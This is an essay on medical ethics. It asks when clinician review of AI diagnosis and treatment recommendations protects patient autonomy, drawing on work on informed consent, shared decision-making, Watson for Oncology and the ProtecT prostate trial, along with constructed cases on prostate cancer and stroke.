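# Clinician Review of AI Diagnosis and Treatment Recommendations: When It Preserves Patient Autonomy

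## Patient autonomy and the moments at which a clinician can review an AI's output

In clinician review, a doctor, nurse or pharmacist checks an AI system's proposal for a patient, then accepts, changes or discards it. AI systems now suggest diagnoses, rank treatments, interview patients and, in a pilot in Utah, renew prescriptions. People usually defend human review on grounds of safety, but it can also affect how much say the patient has. Its timing matters, just as a second opinion about an operation can change the plan only if it comes before the operation.

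*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for human oversight of AI, written partly in response to the European Union's AI Act, which requires people to oversee high-risk systems. It defines oversight as deliberately monitoring a system's output and intervening when something needs correcting. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient does this in real time. A designer who watches many cases for signs that the model is getting worse, and eventually retrains it, does it at the system level. Both reduce harm, but only the radiologist can affect the care of the patient whose scan it is. Gaube and colleagues add that intervening requires both recognizing that something is wrong and having enough control to act on it. A clinician who finds the mistake after treatment may no longer have that control for that patient.

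### What a patient needs in order to choose

Patient autonomy is a patient's ability to make choices in line with their own values. It requires that the patient understand the decision, have real options, be free from coercion and be able to refuse. An AI recommendation can undermine some of these conditions without affecting others.

In an influential account, *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, the bioethicists Faden and Beauchamp (1986) hold that a patient gives informed consent when she substantially understands the proposal, is substantially free of control by others, and intentionally authorizes a professional to go ahead. If she meets the first two conditions but intentionally withholds authorization, she gives an informed refusal. A patient who merely submits to a doctor's order, as a child submits to a school principal's punishment, has assented to it but has not authorized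 it.

Hospitals and courts also use "informed consent" for something thinner, a consent that satisfies whatever rules are in force. Faden and Beauchamp imagine a nineteen-year-old, well informed and long prepared for the question, who agrees to give her twin sister a kidney in a state where the age of consent for surgery is twenty-one. She has autonomously authorized the operation, and the law does not recognize it. The opposite can happen too, and it is the case to watch for with AI: a properly signed form from a patient who was only going along. (Courts have their own tests of what a doctor must disclose, which are a separate matter.)

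Giving patients information can help them understand, but doesn't guarantee that they will. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, Nir Eyal points out that a physician who falls ill may need no explanation, while many participants in clinical trials fail to grasp the risks even when they are explained in plain language. Patients can't take in everything, so someone has to decide which facts about an AI's part in the decision they need. Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues (2026) suggest a usable test in *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making*. The AI's influence is material when its output serves as a reason for selecting, excluding or prioritizing an option, or for deciding how urgent the care is. By this test, a risk estimate that changes the recommended treatment is material, but a spelling aid is not.

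A patient's option set consists of the diagnoses to pursue or treatments to choose that are still open at a given moment. In *Autonomy and Options*, the philosopher Wall borrows Joseph Raz's case of a man who has fallen into a pit. Nobody pushed him and his mind works well, but he has nothing worth choosing between, so he cannot lead his life on his own terms. Adding options does not always help. Wall thinks their quality matters as well as their number and variety, and quality depends on both how good the options are and whether the person sees them as worth taking. He also imagines someone who deliberates among several options and picks the best, when only that one was ever available. The choice lacked something, even though the result was the same. The reverse can happen in medicine, when a patient has three treatments open to him but has heard of only one.

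Wall is writing about whole lives and what makes them go well, so his idea should be applied carefully to a single clinic visit. He allows that people can autonomously close off some of their future options, as they do when they marry, provided they keep enough of them. By the same reasoning, a patient who chooses an irreversible operation, understanding its consequences, has not lost his autonomy just because the alternatives are gone.

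Coercion is the easiest form of pressure to recognize. Eyal gives the usual philosophical definition, which is threatening to leave a person much worse off if she refuses. A ranked list of treatments involves no such threat. It is closer to a case Eyal leaves open, in which a doctor puts the hopeful news at both the beginning and the end of a prognosis to give it more weight. Philosophers have not settled whether that invalidates consent, and putting one treatment at the top of a list is a similar kind of arrangement.

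A competent adult's refusal stops any substantial intervention on her body, even if her doctors recommend it or she has agreed to it several times before. Eyal describes a patient who refuses a safe, urgent operation because he has misunderstood the facts, when there is no time to correct him. His refusal is uninformed, so it is hard to call it autonomous, but present practice still forbids the doctors to restrain him and operate. However, a refusal protects a patient only if it comes before the intervention.

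### Consent, shared decisions and decisions that turn on preference

Consent depends on whether the patient authorized the plan. Faden and Beauchamp call the plan's origin "a matter of indifference." They wrote decades before language models reached the clinic, but it seems to follow that a patient can validly consent to a plan an AI suggested, just as she can to one a surgeon devised. Beauchamp and Childress, whose list of the elements of consent appears in the encyclopedia entry *Informed Consent*, even include the recommendation of a plan among those elements.

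In shared decision-making, the clinician and patient compare the reasonable options together and choose according to the patient's informed preferences. Elwyn, Frosch and colleagues (2012), in *Shared Decision Making*, divide this process into three steps. In "choice talk", the clinician makes sure the patient knows that there is a choice. In "option talk", she explains the alternatives in detail, and in "decision talk", she helps the patient work out what matters most and decide. Elwyn and colleagues stress that patients want time for this and do some of it at home with other people. A patient who hears a ranked answer first starts at decision talk, before the other two steps.

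The effort matters most when a decision is preference-sensitive, meaning that more than one option is medically reasonable and the best one depends on what the patient values. The Dartmouth Atlas Project's 2007 brief, *Preference-sensitive care*, contrasts broken hips with early breast cancer. Surgeons everywhere repair broken hips, patients want the repair, and surgery rates vary little except with the number of fractures. For early breast cancer, removing the whole breast and removing only the tumor give about the same survival but affect patients' lives very differently. In 1992–93, 48 percent of Medicare patients with early breast cancer around Elyria, Ohio, had breast-sparing surgery, compared with less than 12 percent in Columbus and about 1 percent in Rapid City, South Dakota. A reporter who went to Rapid City found that one surgeon did virtually all the breast cancer operations there,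 strongly favored removing the breast, and did not offer the alternative.

The surgeon narrowed those women's options by leaving something out, with no AI or threat involved. Any proposal to use clinician review as protection against narrow AI recommendations has to account for clinicians who do the same.

The same brief describes a Canadian study in which physicians examined people with knee pain and identified those who would benefit from surgery. Only 14 percent of those patients said they wanted it. A system that perfectly predicted clinical suitability would therefore have pointed most of them toward an operation they did not want. Di Palma and colleagues make the general point that predicting outcomes is different from knowing what a patient prefers. A model can estimate what will happen under each treatment, but when patients value those outcomes differently, the choice also depends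 on their preferences.

### Who judges first, and who hears first

Two questions of timing are easily confused. The first is whether the clinician records her judgment before she sees the AI's output (a clinician-first workflow) or sees the output before she judges (an AI-first workflow). The order may matter because of anchoring, the tendency of the first judgment a person sees or makes to influence later ones, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A radiologist who reads the AI's report first may find it hard to assess the scan independently.

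Review can also be early or late with respect to the patient. It is early if a clinician checks the AI's output before it reaches the patient or takes effect, and late if either has already happened.

Whether a doctor forms her own diagnosis before seeing the AI's is independent of whether she reviews the AI's diagnosis before the patient sees it. If she writes down her own diagnosis, compares it with the AI's and then calls the patient in, the review is clinician-first and early. If she reads the AI's diagnosis before forming her own, but still before calling the patient in, the review is AI-first and early. If a chatbot gave the patient its diagnosis on Sunday evening and the doctor reviews it on Monday, the review is late. This is true even if she reads only the patient's account of his symptoms and commits to a diagnosis before looking at the chatbot's. A clinician-first rule may protect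 the doctor's judgment from the AI's influence, but by itself it does nothing for a patient who saw the AI's diagnosis the night before.

"Late" can also describe different situations. A patient may have heard a recommendation that nobody has acted on yet. Or the output may have taken effect without the patient hearing about it, as when software reorders a queue of scans and some people wait longer.

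### A constructed example: localized prostate cancer

The patient in this case is invented, but the trial results are real. A 64-year-old man has cancer confined to the prostate. He could choose surgery to remove the prostate, radiotherapy, or active surveillance, which means regular tests, with treatment only if the cancer shows signs of progressing. *From Radical Treatment to Structured Active Surveillance* (Rodríguez-Parras, Román-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) describes surveillance as the preferred starting point for suitable men with confirmed low-risk disease. Suppose this man's cancer carries somewhat more risk than that, and his urologist considers all three options reasonable. An AI system ranks surgery first.

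The ranking is not necessarily a mistake. Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues (2023) followed 1,643 men whom the British ProtecT trial had randomly assigned to monitoring, surgery or radiotherapy. The results after a median follow-up of 15 years were as follows:

| Assigned to | Died of prostate cancer | Cancer spread (metastases) |
|---|---|---|
| Active monitoring | 3.1% | 9.4% |
| Surgery | 2.2% | 4.7% |
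| Radiotherapy | 2.9% | 5.0% |

The differences in deaths were small enough to be chance. The side effects differed as well. Compared with monitoring, surgery did more harm to sexual function and continence, and radiotherapy to sexual and bowel function, according to *Modelling the lifetime cost-effectiveness of radical prostatectomy, radiotherapy and active monitoring*, which draws on the same trial. An AI that scored treatments by the chance of avoiding spread would put surgery a hair above radiotherapy and well clear of monitoring. One that scored them by continence would not put surgery on top at all. (ProtecT's monitoring relied mainly on blood tests and lacked today's MRI scans, so for this man the figures are a rough guide.)

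Suppose, finally, that he dreads incontinence and could live with a somewhat higher risk of spread. Nobody has asked him yet.

If the clinician steps in (a) before the AI produces any ranking, she can ask the patient what he values while all three options, and refusing them all, are still open to him. She has no output to review yet, but she is learning what she will need to know to review it. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Care* (Macri and Roberts, 2023), a guide for clinicians, recommends roughly this order: check that the patient understands his illness, ask about his values, and only then discuss the options, including any use of AI. However, Elwyn and colleagues argue that people who lack information cannot yet assess what is important to them. A man who has never considered what incontinence would mean at work may give an answer that he would change a week later, so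 the clinician will have to come back to the question.

If the clinician comes in (b) after the AI ranks the treatments but before the patient hears the ranking, the review is early. His medical options are unchanged, but how many of them he sees now depends on her. She can notice that the AI weighed spread and ignored continence, lay out the three courses side by side, and offer him appointments with both a urologist and a radiation oncologist, as the review article *Prostate Cancer* advises for localized disease. But the ranking can also anchor her, so that she speaks warmly of surgery and mentions surveillance only in passing. He then goes home with one option in mind, unaware that an AI was involved. By Di Palma and colleagues' test, the AI's influence is material and he should be told about it. Early review puts a gatekeeper between the AI and the patient, as there was in Rapid City.

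At moment (c), the patient has heard that the AI ranks surgery first, and the operation is some weeks off. The review comes late, but all three options are still medically open to him, and he can cancel the operation. Hearing the ranking may, however, have changed how he sees the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* distinguishes freedom, which concerns what a person is able to do, from autonomy, which concerns whether the desires that move him are authentically his own. He is still free in this sense, but it is harder to tell, perhaps even for him, whether his leaning toward surgery is his own. Anchoring may well affect patients as it does clinicians, but this needs to be tested. Hearing the ranking early might even help him if he arrives with better questions and his doctor has to explain herself more fully, a hypothesis that Di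 Palma and colleagues discuss. The clinician can still reopen the choice by telling him that there are three reasonable options, explaining which outcome the AI scored, and making clear that the date of the operation can be changed.

By (d), after surgery, the patient can no longer choose surveillance instead of treatment. He can still have radiotherapy, but only in addition to surgery. In ProtecT, doctors discussed it with men who had signs of remaining cancer or a blood marker above a set level after the operation. A clinician who discovers only now that nobody asked the patient about continence can tell him so, treat what is treatable, and change the process for future patients. If he had understood the tradeoff and wanted the operation anyway, none of this would count against his autonomy, for the reason Wall gives about commitments. But review at this stage cannot repair a decision he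 made without that understanding.

The courses also differ in how many options they leave open. In ProtecT, 61 percent of the men assigned to monitoring had surgery or radiotherapy by the end of follow-up. Starting with monitoring left both treatments available to most men, though the cancer spread more often than when men started with treatment. A man who starts with surgery cannot choose surveillance later. A late review is therefore probably less harmful to this patient if the AI ranked surveillance first, and much more harmful if it ranked surgery first and everyone acted on the ranking.

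### When waiting for review closes an option

A second invented case gives a reason to doubt that review should always come before anything happens to the patient. A woman arrives at a small hospital at night with an acute stroke. An AI reads her head scan, finds no bleeding, and recommends a drug that dissolves clots. The drug is worth giving only for a limited time after the stroke begins, and it is dangerous if the AI has missed a bleed. The specialist who could check the scan is busy with someone else.

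When the woman arrived at the hospital, she could take the drug or go without it. If the hospital withholds the AI's output until the specialist is free, and the time for giving the drug runs out in the meantime, she has to go without it even though nobody chose that. In that case, a review that is early by definition has narrowed her options.

Skipping the check is not obviously better. Gaube and colleagues discuss a similar case, an AI tool that looks for acute bleeding on head scans, and list missed findings, delayed diagnosis and unnecessary interventions as its risks. The hospital might have the emergency doctor look at the scan at once while nurses prepare the drug, and leave the specialist's fuller reading for later. If the woman cannot speak and no one can find out her wishes in time, doctors may treat her on the presumption that she would have agreed, an exception that Eyal describes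 as consistent with the spirit of informed consent. A slow review can keep her from getting the treatment she is presumed to want, just as a refusal to treat her could.

The two patients differ in how fast their options expire. The man with prostate cancer can take some weeks to get a second opinion and lose little. Early review protects the woman's choice only if it finishes before the drug stops being useful.

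### What to ask of a study

A reader of any study in this field should ask what the clinicians reviewed, when they reviewed it, and whether anyone measured the patient's options. The clinicians might have reviewed a diagnosis, a ranked list of treatments, a message to the patient or a prescription. A doctor who confirms a diagnosis may not have checked that every reasonable treatment is still available to the patient. The reader also needs to know whether clinicians saw the AI's output before or after forming their own judgment, and whether they reviewed it before or after the patient heard it.

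Studies leave the question about options unanswered more often than the others. Di Palma and colleagues gathered 21 sources on AI and shared decisions, but only a minority directly measured the quality of the shared decision; many measured accuracy, usability or workload. Giorgetti, Giorgetti and colleagues (2026) selected 78 studies for *AI and shared decision-making*, including 30 conceptual papers and six experiments. If an experiment found that clinicians catch more of an AI's errors when they commit to a judgment first, that would be useful, but it would not show whether the man with prostate cancer ever heard about surveillance.

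## Ethical arguments: does an AI recommendation narrow the patient's choice?

Well before language models reached the clinic, ethicists were arguing about the ranked lists of cancer treatments that IBM's Watson for Oncology produced. In *Computer knows best?*, the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall (2019) used the program to argue that a medically sound list can still steer a patient toward a treatment that suits somebody else's values. Her argument depends on whether the patient's values are considered before or after the treatments are ranked, so it affects when a clinician should step in.

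### What Watson ranked, and how

Watson took a patient's details from the medical record, including age, the type and stage of the cancer, other illnesses and test results. The doctor checked these and added anything missing. According to *The first steps in the evaluation of a "black-box" decision support tool* (2018), Watson then selected treatments from consensus guidelines, and specialists at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained it to refine the selection. It sorted the treatments into three groups, which the review *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence* (2023) lists as "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". The groups appeared in green, amber and red on the doctor's screen. The doctor could also open the supporting literature for each treatment and read about side effects such as vomiting and anemia.

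McDougall reports that Watson ranked the options by disease-free survival, meaning how long patients live after treatment without signs of the cancer. She describes the value behind this ranking as maximizing lifespan. But a drug can delay a relapse without lengthening the patient's life, so even someone who only wanted to live as long as possible might have found Watson's ranking slightly wrong.

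Watson's sorting of treatments into groups also depended on values. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* (2024) points out that chemotherapy regimens trade length of life against comfort in different ways, so putting one in the green group is a value judgment. Watson's training may have added other value judgments. Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence*, repeat reports that Watson often recommended unsafe and incorrect treatments. They say its developers trained it on hypothetical patients and the views of a few experts for each cancer, not on guidelines, which is hard to reconcile with the 2018 account. If they are right, a treatment could be at the bottom of the list because those few experts disliked it, and a doctor reading the list could not tell why.

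### McDougall's argument

The argument has five premises:

1. The best treatment depends partly on the patient's values. One person with a terminal cancer chooses palliative care, another chooses more chemotherapy, and both can be right.
2. Ranking treatments means applying some value, because the treatments do different things to people.
3. Watson applied the same value to everyone, and did not make it obvious.
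4. Doctors and patients may therefore mistake the top of the list for the right answer, when it is right only for a patient who wants what the system maximizes.
5. Respect for autonomy requires the patient's own values to drive the ranking.

McDougall concludes that systems like Watson threaten shared decision-making and could bring back paternalism, with a computer instead of a doctor determining what is best for the patient.

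The first two premises are hard to deny for any preference-sensitive decision. The third describes one product, which a company could change. The fourth is a prediction about psychology that needs experimental support. The argument depends most on the fifth. An obvious objection to it is that the doctor can look at the ranked list, tell the patient about the options and their side effects, and decide with him which one fits. McDougall answers that this is fundamentally different from shared decision-making, because it turns the patient's values into a reaction to an existing list. By her standard, a doctor who checks the ranking before the patient hears it is still too late if nobody consulted the patient before the system ranked the options.

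The order may matter even if the patient hears everything, for two possible reasons. The first is anchoring, which may keep doctor and patient from seriously considering the lower-ranked options. The second is closer to what McDougall says about diminishing the patient's role. A patient who comments on someone else's list has a smaller part in the decision than one whose priorities produced the list, even if both end up with the same treatment. Experiments could undermine the first reason but not the second, though many patients might not care about the second as long as they get the treatment they want.

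McDougall's remedy is "value-flexible" design, in which the system ranks treatments by the individual patient's values. She builds on value-sensitive design, an older approach whose practitioners ask which human values a technology affects and design with those in mind. They have mostly looked for values that a community shares, which helps little when two patients with the same tumor want different things. The nearest precedent she finds is a simulation for urban planning, where people hold strong and opposed views. Its designers decided not to favor anyone's values in advance, and instead let each group say what mattered to it and judge the alternatives by those values.

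A cancer system on this model would ask patients about their priorities before ranking treatments. McDougall thinks it could improve on ordinary care, since few clinicians now consistently try to involve patients in decisions. She leaves open how the system would handle priorities that change during the illness.

### Advice, decisions and doctors who already rank

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci (2019), in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, replied to McDougall with three objections. The first, that Watson is machine learning and not AI, makes little difference to a patient looking at a list. The second is that McDougall generalizes from one version of one company's product. He says machine learning could take in the variety of patients' values, and is better placed to do so than "overworked oncologists". This is more plausible now in one respect, because a language model can read a patient's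 priorities in the patient's own words, though it may not weigh them properly. But it is hardly an objection to McDougall, who wants such a system. In her rejoinder, *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI* (2019), she insists that she had described opportunities as well as risks.

Di Nucci's third, more serious objection is that Watson gives advice, while the clinician and patient make the decision. Respect for autonomy requires involving patients in the decision, but not in preparing the evidence for it. That seems right as long as the doctor treats Watson's list as one piece of evidence among others, but it is less convincing when the list determines what she and the patient discuss. Onder and Ilkilic (2026), in *Can health technologies be "care optimizers"?*, argue that when a system presents some treatments and excludes others, it frames the clinician's judgment, even though it does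 not dictate the result. Similarly, the test from Di Palma and colleagues counts excluding an option as a material influence. If the patient never hears of a treatment because it was left out of the list, the system's advice has determined part of the decision.

Di Nucci also complains that critics worry about ranking only when a machine does it. Doctors have long presented patients with ranked options, and the patients' values have entered the decision afterward. The surgeon in Rapid City went further by not offering breast-sparing surgery at all. A system that listed the operation, even in amber, would have given his patients more choice. McDougall accepts that human practice often falls short, but thinks new technology should do better. AI can also give patients more options by finding disease sooner. *AI and Its Shifting Roles in the Therapeutic Relationship* (2026) points out that a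 prompt diagnosis lets people act before physical decline reduces their options.

Whether an AI recommendation narrows a patient's choice depends partly on what it replaces. A shared system could still be worse than a biased surgeon in one respect. A woman in Rapid City could, with some trouble, travel to a surgeon who worked differently, but if every hospital within reach uses the same AI ranking of treatments, her second opinion may start from the same list as the first.

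In *Using Artificial Intelligence (Watson for Oncology) for Treatment Recommendations Amongst Chinese Patients* (2018), a feasibility study in lung cancer, doctors considered the patient's wishes only after Watson had made its recommendations. They then chose among these according to the patient's condition, finances and willingness to accept treatment. Before Watson could produce the recommendations, an oncologist had to confirm whether the patient could undergo radical surgery or radiotherapy. The doctors could also have asked about the patient's values at that point, although Watson, as McDougall describes it, would not have used the answer to rank treatments.

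Di Nucci ends by worrying that if the system includes the patient's point of view in its calculation, its advice might become opaque and no longer purely medical. This is in tension with his claim that Watson is well placed to take values into account, but the worry is reasonable. Suppose the score for surgery drops. The doctor needs to know whether the operation works badly for men like this patient or whether this patient dislikes its side effects. She can tell only if the system shows its predictions separately from the weight it gives them.

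Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, try to make the dispute more precise by borrowing a distinction from the philosopher Jonathan Pugh. Decisional autonomy concerns how a person arrives at a decision, and practical autonomy concerns whether he can act on it. They argue that the way Watson presents its results might affect decisional autonomy, and the way it produces knowledge might affect practical autonomy. For instance, a green label could give a man the false belief that surgery is better on every count. A doctor can correct that by explaining the label at any time before the operation. But if the system's evidence doesn't cover a treatment that would suit him, explaining the list will not help, and someone has to supply the missing treatment.

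They also suggest a way to measure the effect. Researchers who study patient decision aids (leaflets or programs that set out the options) often measure value-congruence, which is roughly whether people choose the treatment that fits what they say matters to them. Researchers could compare value-congruence between patients whose doctors used Watson and patients whose doctors did not. This would make McDougall's complaint testable, but researchers would have to ask patients about their values before they saw the ranking. A man who has already seen surgery shown in green may report values that fit surgery, which would make the ranking look harmless. Even with this precaution, value-congruence cannot fully stand in for autonomy, because a domineering doctor who guessed every patient's wishes correctly would get a perfect score.

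### Deferring to a system that cannot give reasons

Bjerring and Busch (2021) argue that if an AI becomes reliably better than doctors, a doctor ought to bring her verdict into line with the system's, because she ought to follow the best available source of knowledge. But many such systems are black boxes, meaning that nobody can trace how they got from the patient's data to the recommendation. The doctor then has no reasons to give the patient, and he cannot weigh the recommendation against his own values. In their view, she therefore violates central principles of patient-centered medicine by meeting her duty to follow the evidence. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) quote and criticize Bjerring and Busch in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*.

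If Bjerring and Busch are right, the timing of the review hardly matters, because a doctor who is bound to agree with the recommendation will leave the same options open whether she reads it before the patient does or a week later. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the person-centred, doctor-patient relationship* (Sauerbrei, Kerasidou and colleagues, 2023), a review of 45 papers, describes a similar danger, a new paternalism in which the AI decides for both patients and doctors.

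The weak point in this argument is the word "better". Pozzi and colleagues note that accuracy is a natural measure for a diagnosis but fits a treatment recommendation less well. A test can show whether a patient has a blood clot in the lung, but not whether the 64-year-old man with prostate cancer should risk incontinence to lower the chance of spread. His urologist might have good reason to defer to an AI's prediction that surgery would halve that chance, even if she could not follow how the AI arrived at it, because researchers can check such predictions against what happened to other patients. She would have no such reason to defer to its ranking of surgery over surveillance, because there is no record of the "correct" ranking to check it against.

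Pozzi and colleagues discuss a hypothetical case. A 75-year-old arrives at the emergency department short of breath, with a small clot in a minor artery of the lung and a history of bleeding from the gut. An AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners. Dr. Parker, an experienced clinician, would rather give no treatment and watch closely. The guidelines do not settle which option is better. Dr. Parker knows from talking to the patient that they have had bad experiences with blood thinners and are worried about bleeding, but the AI's comparison with similar patients leaves this out.

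Pozzi and colleagues argue that disagreements like the one between Dr. Parker and the AI can be valuable in themselves. This one is useful to the patient because it suggests that at least two courses of treatment are reasonable. If Dr. Parker tells the patient so before the first dose, the patient gains an option that they would not hear about if she quietly overruled or deferred to the AI.

Kempt and Nagel propose that a second physician review the case when the AI and the first physician disagree, an idea Pozzi and colleagues also discuss. That might help this patient, but only if there is a disagreement. If someone had trained an AI on surgery as it was practiced in Rapid City, the AI and the surgeon would have agreed nearly every time, and few of the women's cases would have reached a second physician.

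### Refusing the AI, or contesting what it found

The philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm would give the patient more direct control. In *The right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning by artificial intelligence* (2020), they argue that patients should be able to opt out of AI involvement because doctors help patients form preferences and act on them, AI systems can be biased and opaque, and patients may have rational worries about AI's effects on health care and society. In *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics* (2020), they argue that patients should be able to challenge an AI's findings, which requires knowing what data the system used, how it might be biased, how well it performs, and how the work was split between it and the clinicians.

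A more recent paper on large language models, *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* (2026), is more skeptical about refusal. It argues that patients have strong claims over what happens to their bodies and their health information but a weaker claim over which aids a clinician uses to think, so autonomy alone does not give them an unrestricted right to forbid one. An objection carries more weight if it protects something specific, as when a patient does not want her records to go to an outside company or doubts that anyone has validated the model on people like her. This seems a sensible limit, since few people would say that a patient can forbid her doctor to consult a textbook. But a textbook does not rank her options, so the comparison gets weaker as the system does more of the ranking.

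The right to refuse the use of AI and the right to contest its recommendation apply at different times. A patient has to refuse before the doctor sees the output, because the doctor cannot unread it and may not be able to keep a promise to ignore it if anchoring is strong. The patient therefore has to know in advance that the doctor plans to use an AI, which is one reason the duty to disclose AI use matters. A patient can contest a recommendation only after the AI has produced it, and there must be enough time before treatment for someone to reconsider it. The man with prostate cancer has weeks to do this, but the woman with the stroke does not have time and may not be able to speak.

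Refusing an AI recommendation can also narrow a patient's options. The patient still relies on a clinician who has their own habits and preferred treatments, and in some towns that clinician is the only surgeon.

### Room to disagree, and someone to answer for the decision

All of these positions need a clinician who can depart from the AI's recommendation. In *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support*, Funer and Wiesing (2024) argue that doctors should have this freedom because general rules cannot foresee each patient's circumstances and wishes, so someone has to adapt the rules to the patient. They do not think doctors deserve it for its own sake. Unlike a patient, who may choose against all good reasons because it is his life, a doctor has no right to be arbitrary.

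Funer and Wiesing accept that a clinician's discretion may shrink if an AI serves the patient's well-being and wishes better than she does. She is not then free to simply ignore the system, though she may still depart from it if she has arguments that something else is best for this patient.

To use this freedom, a doctor needs enough information about the system to judge its output, the skill to discuss that output with the patient, and working conditions that leave her a real choice. Funer and Wiesing see problems with all three. The system may offer no reasons. A person who disagrees with an AI often has to produce more and better evidence than went into the recommendation, so agreeing is easier. Fear of lawsuits could turn recommendations into near-commands, and a doctor in a short-staffed clinic may not have time to check them properly. They warn against designs that formally require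 a doctor's review when the task exceeds what she can do. Such a review satisfies an early-review rule without helping the patient.

However, a clinician's freedom to disagree helps a patient's preferences count only if the clinician has found out what those preferences are. Even full professional freedom was not enough in the case of the surgeon in Rapid City.

That suggests the clinician should talk to the patient before she opens the AI's recommendation. If she has only medical grounds for disagreeing with the AI, she has to dispute its evidence, an argument Funer and Wiesing expect her to avoid or lose. But if she knows that the patient dreads incontinence, she can accept all the AI's figures for the spread of the cancer and still have good reason to offer him surveillance.

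Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, physicians at the University of Virginia and Harvard, defend the clinician's role on different grounds. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) describes their commentary, published in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2026. They grant that AI can already match or beat doctors at some tasks, such as diagnosis from written cases. But they distinguish diagnosis from management, the choice of tests, treatments and follow-up. Management has no single correct answer because it involves deciding which risks this patient should take. Trials and guidelines mostly reflect the kinds of people studied, and real patients often have other illnesses, difficult circumstances or different goals. Departing from the technically correct answer is often good medicine, they write, and "someone must answer for that deviation."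 A more accurate AI would improve the information behind the decision, but it would still have nothing to lose if the patient did badly.

Accountability of this kind does not necessarily protect a patient's choice. A urologist who knows she will have to answer for a cancer that spreads may press for surgery, since nobody is likely to blame her for incontinence that the consent form mentioned. Parsons and Rodman also say that doctors should work with patients on hard choices, and this matters more for autonomy than having doctors own the risk. The patient has to live with the result, so he needs a say in which risk to take.

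Accountability does not require early review either. A doctor can answer for a decision months later, and a hospital can assign responsibility to someone who never looked at the recommendation. But Parsons and Rodman add that ownership is real "only when the clinician still reasons about the decision" and has a stake in how it turns out. Reasoning about a decision, unlike explaining it, has to happen while the decision is still open. With this condition, their argument supports review before treatment, though not necessarily before the patient hears the recommendation.

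### How widely ethicists share these worries

In June 2026, Mohammadnejad, Raiesifar and colleagues published a systematic review, *Ethical challenges to patient autonomy in the era of artificial intelligence*. They searched PubMed, Scopus, Web of Science, the Cochrane Library and ScienceDirect for studies published between January 2010 and June 2025. After screening and a quality assessment, they kept 14 studies and grouped the findings into seven themes: the philosophical dimensions of autonomy, human-centered design, threats to people's capacity to think for themselves, inequality, covert influence, the division of authority between humans and AI, and the need for transparency, dialogue and flexibility.

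The review found arguments on both sides. AI can support autonomy by giving patients better information and making shared decisions easier, but it can weaken autonomy if patients accept its output without reflection or if care moves ahead without really involving them. A summary by Omnicuris, a medical education site, highlights two of the review's warnings: opaque systems may "nudge" patients toward particular choices, and clinicians who rely too heavily on AI may lose their skills. Losing those skills is a problem for clinician review because a doctor who no longer habitually thinks of alternatives will be poor at noticing that one is missing.

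The theme of covert influence is close to McDougall's complaint. Covert influence includes the order and framing of options, so telling a patient that an AI took part would not be enough. The patient would also need to know how it ordered the list. A review of this sort shows that a concern recurs in the literature, but it cannot show how often an AI has deprived a patient of an option. Fourteen studies is also a small number for fifteen years.

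### Asking before the ranking, or correcting it afterward

McDougall's fifth premise implies that it is better to ask about the patient's values before the system ranks treatments than to correct the ranking later. To see when this is true, suppose an AI scores the three treatments for the man with prostate cancer from 0 to 10 on two outcomes. The scores are invented but roughly follow the pattern in the ProtecT trial.

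| Treatment | Controlling the cancer | Avoiding side effects | Both weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 9 | 3 | 6.0 |
| Radiotherapy | 8 | 6 | 7.0 |
| Surveillance | 6 | 9 | 7.5 |

A system that scores treatments only on cancer control ranks surgery first and surveillance last. If the man cares equally about cancer control and side effects, the order reverses. Let *w* be the share of the weight he puts on controlling the cancer, with the rest going to side effects. Each treatment then scores *w* times its first number plus (1 − *w*) times its second. Surveillance comes first if *w* is below 0.6, radiotherapy if it is between 0.6 and 0.75, and surgery if it is above 0.75. Each treatment is the best choice for some patients, and the doctor cannot tell from the tumor how much weight a patient puts on each outcome.

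Now suppose the doctor sees all three treatments with both columns of scores. She can apply the man's weights to those scores and get the same order whether she learns his priorities before or after the AI ranks the treatments. The case for asking him first then rests on anchoring and on McDougall's point about the patient's role.

The result changes if the system shows only its top two options. It ranks by cancer control, so it shows surgery and radiotherapy and leaves out surveillance. The doctor asks the man what he values, finds that he weighs the outcomes equally, and moves radiotherapy (7.0) above surgery (6.0). She has corrected the ranking conscientiously, but he still hasn't heard of surveillance, the treatment that suits him best. If the system had applied his weights before it cut the list, it would have ranked surveillance first.

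A reviewer who does not know the patient's values can sometimes restore the missing option. A urologist knows that surveillance exists and is reasonable for a man like this, so she can put it back on medical knowledge alone and let him decide how much it matters. To do this, she needs the time and independence that Funer and Wiesing describe, and she needs to notice a gap in a list that may look complete. Medical knowledge is not always enough, though. Options that few patients want, such as stopping chemotherapy in order to travel while one still can, are the easiest to leave off. A doctor who does not know that her patient has been hoping to see his daughter abroad has no particular reason to think of that option, and she cannot learn of his hope if she reviews the list without him.

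Asking patients what they value before they learn about the treatments is difficult because, as Elwyn and colleagues argue, uninformed patients cannot yet say what matters to them. If a man says he wants to live as long as possible, and a value-flexible system then hides every treatment that scores poorly on survival, it has used his own values to narrow his options. This could be harder to notice than Watson's fixed rule, because the ranking would look as if it came from him. It is safer to ask him beforehand, keep every medically reasonable treatment on the list whatever its score, and ask again once he understands the treatments. This takes two conversations, but at least one can be short.

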